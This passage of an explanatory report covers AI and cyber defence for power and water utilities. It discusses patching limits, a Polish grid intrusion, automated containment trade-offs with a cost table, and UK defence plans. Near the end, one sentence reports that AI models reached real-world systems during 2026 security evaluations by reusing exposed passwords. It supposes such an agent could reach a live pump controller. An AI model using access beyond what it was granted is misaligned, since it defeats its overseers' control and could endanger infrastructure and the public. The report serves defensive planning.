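However, best practice is harder to apply in a substation than in an office. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A utility can reduce its exposure, but it can't patch relays within hours when it plans outages weeks ahead and has to test each update first.

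Some weaknesses are also not on anyone's list. The intruders at the smaller Polish plant entered through a private cellular network that the grid company used to reach remote equipment. A wrong setting let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska believes nobody had seen this route in a real attack before, and its surveys found the same setting at many Polish organisations. A utility could have secured every internet connection and still had this gap. Monitoring inside the network, with either fixed rules or a learned model, would then have been its remaining chance to notice an intruder.

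### Letting software act without a person

The FBI's December notice goes further than the 2025 guidance, which the FBI co-signed and which advises keeping a person in the loop. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau wants organisations to automate basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems, and let staff review it afterwards. The two documents are compatible if the guidance applies to the plant and the notice applies mainly to online applications, cloud services and systems open to customers or suppliers, which Skinner names as the notice's focus.

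*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument of Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, that defenders can't automate as freely as attackers. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and little is lost when it fails. A defender's tool gets no such signal and works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon accepts that organisations can't simply wait for better tools, and suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for analysts.

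The NCSC's framework judges an automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these tests to four actions.

| Automatic action | Effect of a false alarm | How staff undo it | Case for automating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a program that changes canary files on an office computer | One program stops | Restart the program | Strong |
| Disable one vendor's account | The vendor's engineer can't log in | Re-enable it after a phone call | Good, except during planned maintenance |
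| Cut one substation's outside link | Staff can't operate its breakers remotely | Restore the link from the control centre, or drive there | Possible, with a limit on how many sites it can cut off |
| Open a breaker | Thousands of homes may lose power | Close it again after checks | Weak for an AI detector, since relays already respond to faults |

Automatically isolating a substation by cutting its link is worthwhile only if false alarms are infrequent enough. Suppose each needless isolation costs $1,000 in crew time, and a successful intrusion costs $4 million and happens once every ten years. Automatic isolation is then worth at most $400,000 a year. With 2,102 false alarms a year, it costs $2.1 million and isn't worthwhile. If there is only one false alarm a week, the annual cost falls to $52,000, and it easily pays for itself.

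The worst case is much worse than that average. On the freezing morning when every transformer's oil is cold, the detector flags all 40 substations and the software isolates them. The control room loses remote control of the whole network at a time of high demand, much as the Polish grid company lost contact with 30 energy farms. An intruder who learned how the detector works could also set it off deliberately. Requiring a person to approve each isolation after the first would keep the effects of a false alarm small and predictable, but it would also slow the response to an intruder who attacked several sites at once.

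Revoking an account is a better place to start, but in the substation example it would not have cooled the transformer, because the intruder had already switched off the fans. Staff would still have had to send a technician.

### Earlier access for defenders

Some policy researchers propose differential access, which means giving defenders capable AI before attackers can get it, or on easier terms. Large software companies already show what defenders can achieve with AI. Martin's November report quotes the NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, as saying that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Horne credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing.

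A utility benefits from a patch only after installing it, and attackers can study a published patch to learn which weakness it fixes. A utility that updates its relays once a year could therefore be worse off for a while, even as the software improves.

Britain plans to help more directly. The accountancy body ICAEW reports that the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology are developing Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents for defence on a national scale. According to Martin's September report, it aims to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure. It is still a plan, and the NCSC itself considers making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy an unsolved problem. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as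 reusing exposed passwords. An agent that did the same inside a water company's network could reach a live pump controller.

A small operator probably needs help fixing weaknesses more than it needs a better model. A town water department with two technicians could use a better model to produce a long list of weaknesses, but many would be in controllers that it can't patch without stopping the pumps. It would get more from a shared service that ranked the weaknesses, tested the fixes on spare equipment and sent somebody to install them. If the service also ran the detectors, it could watch several small utilities at once and compare their alarms, which none of them could afford to do alone.
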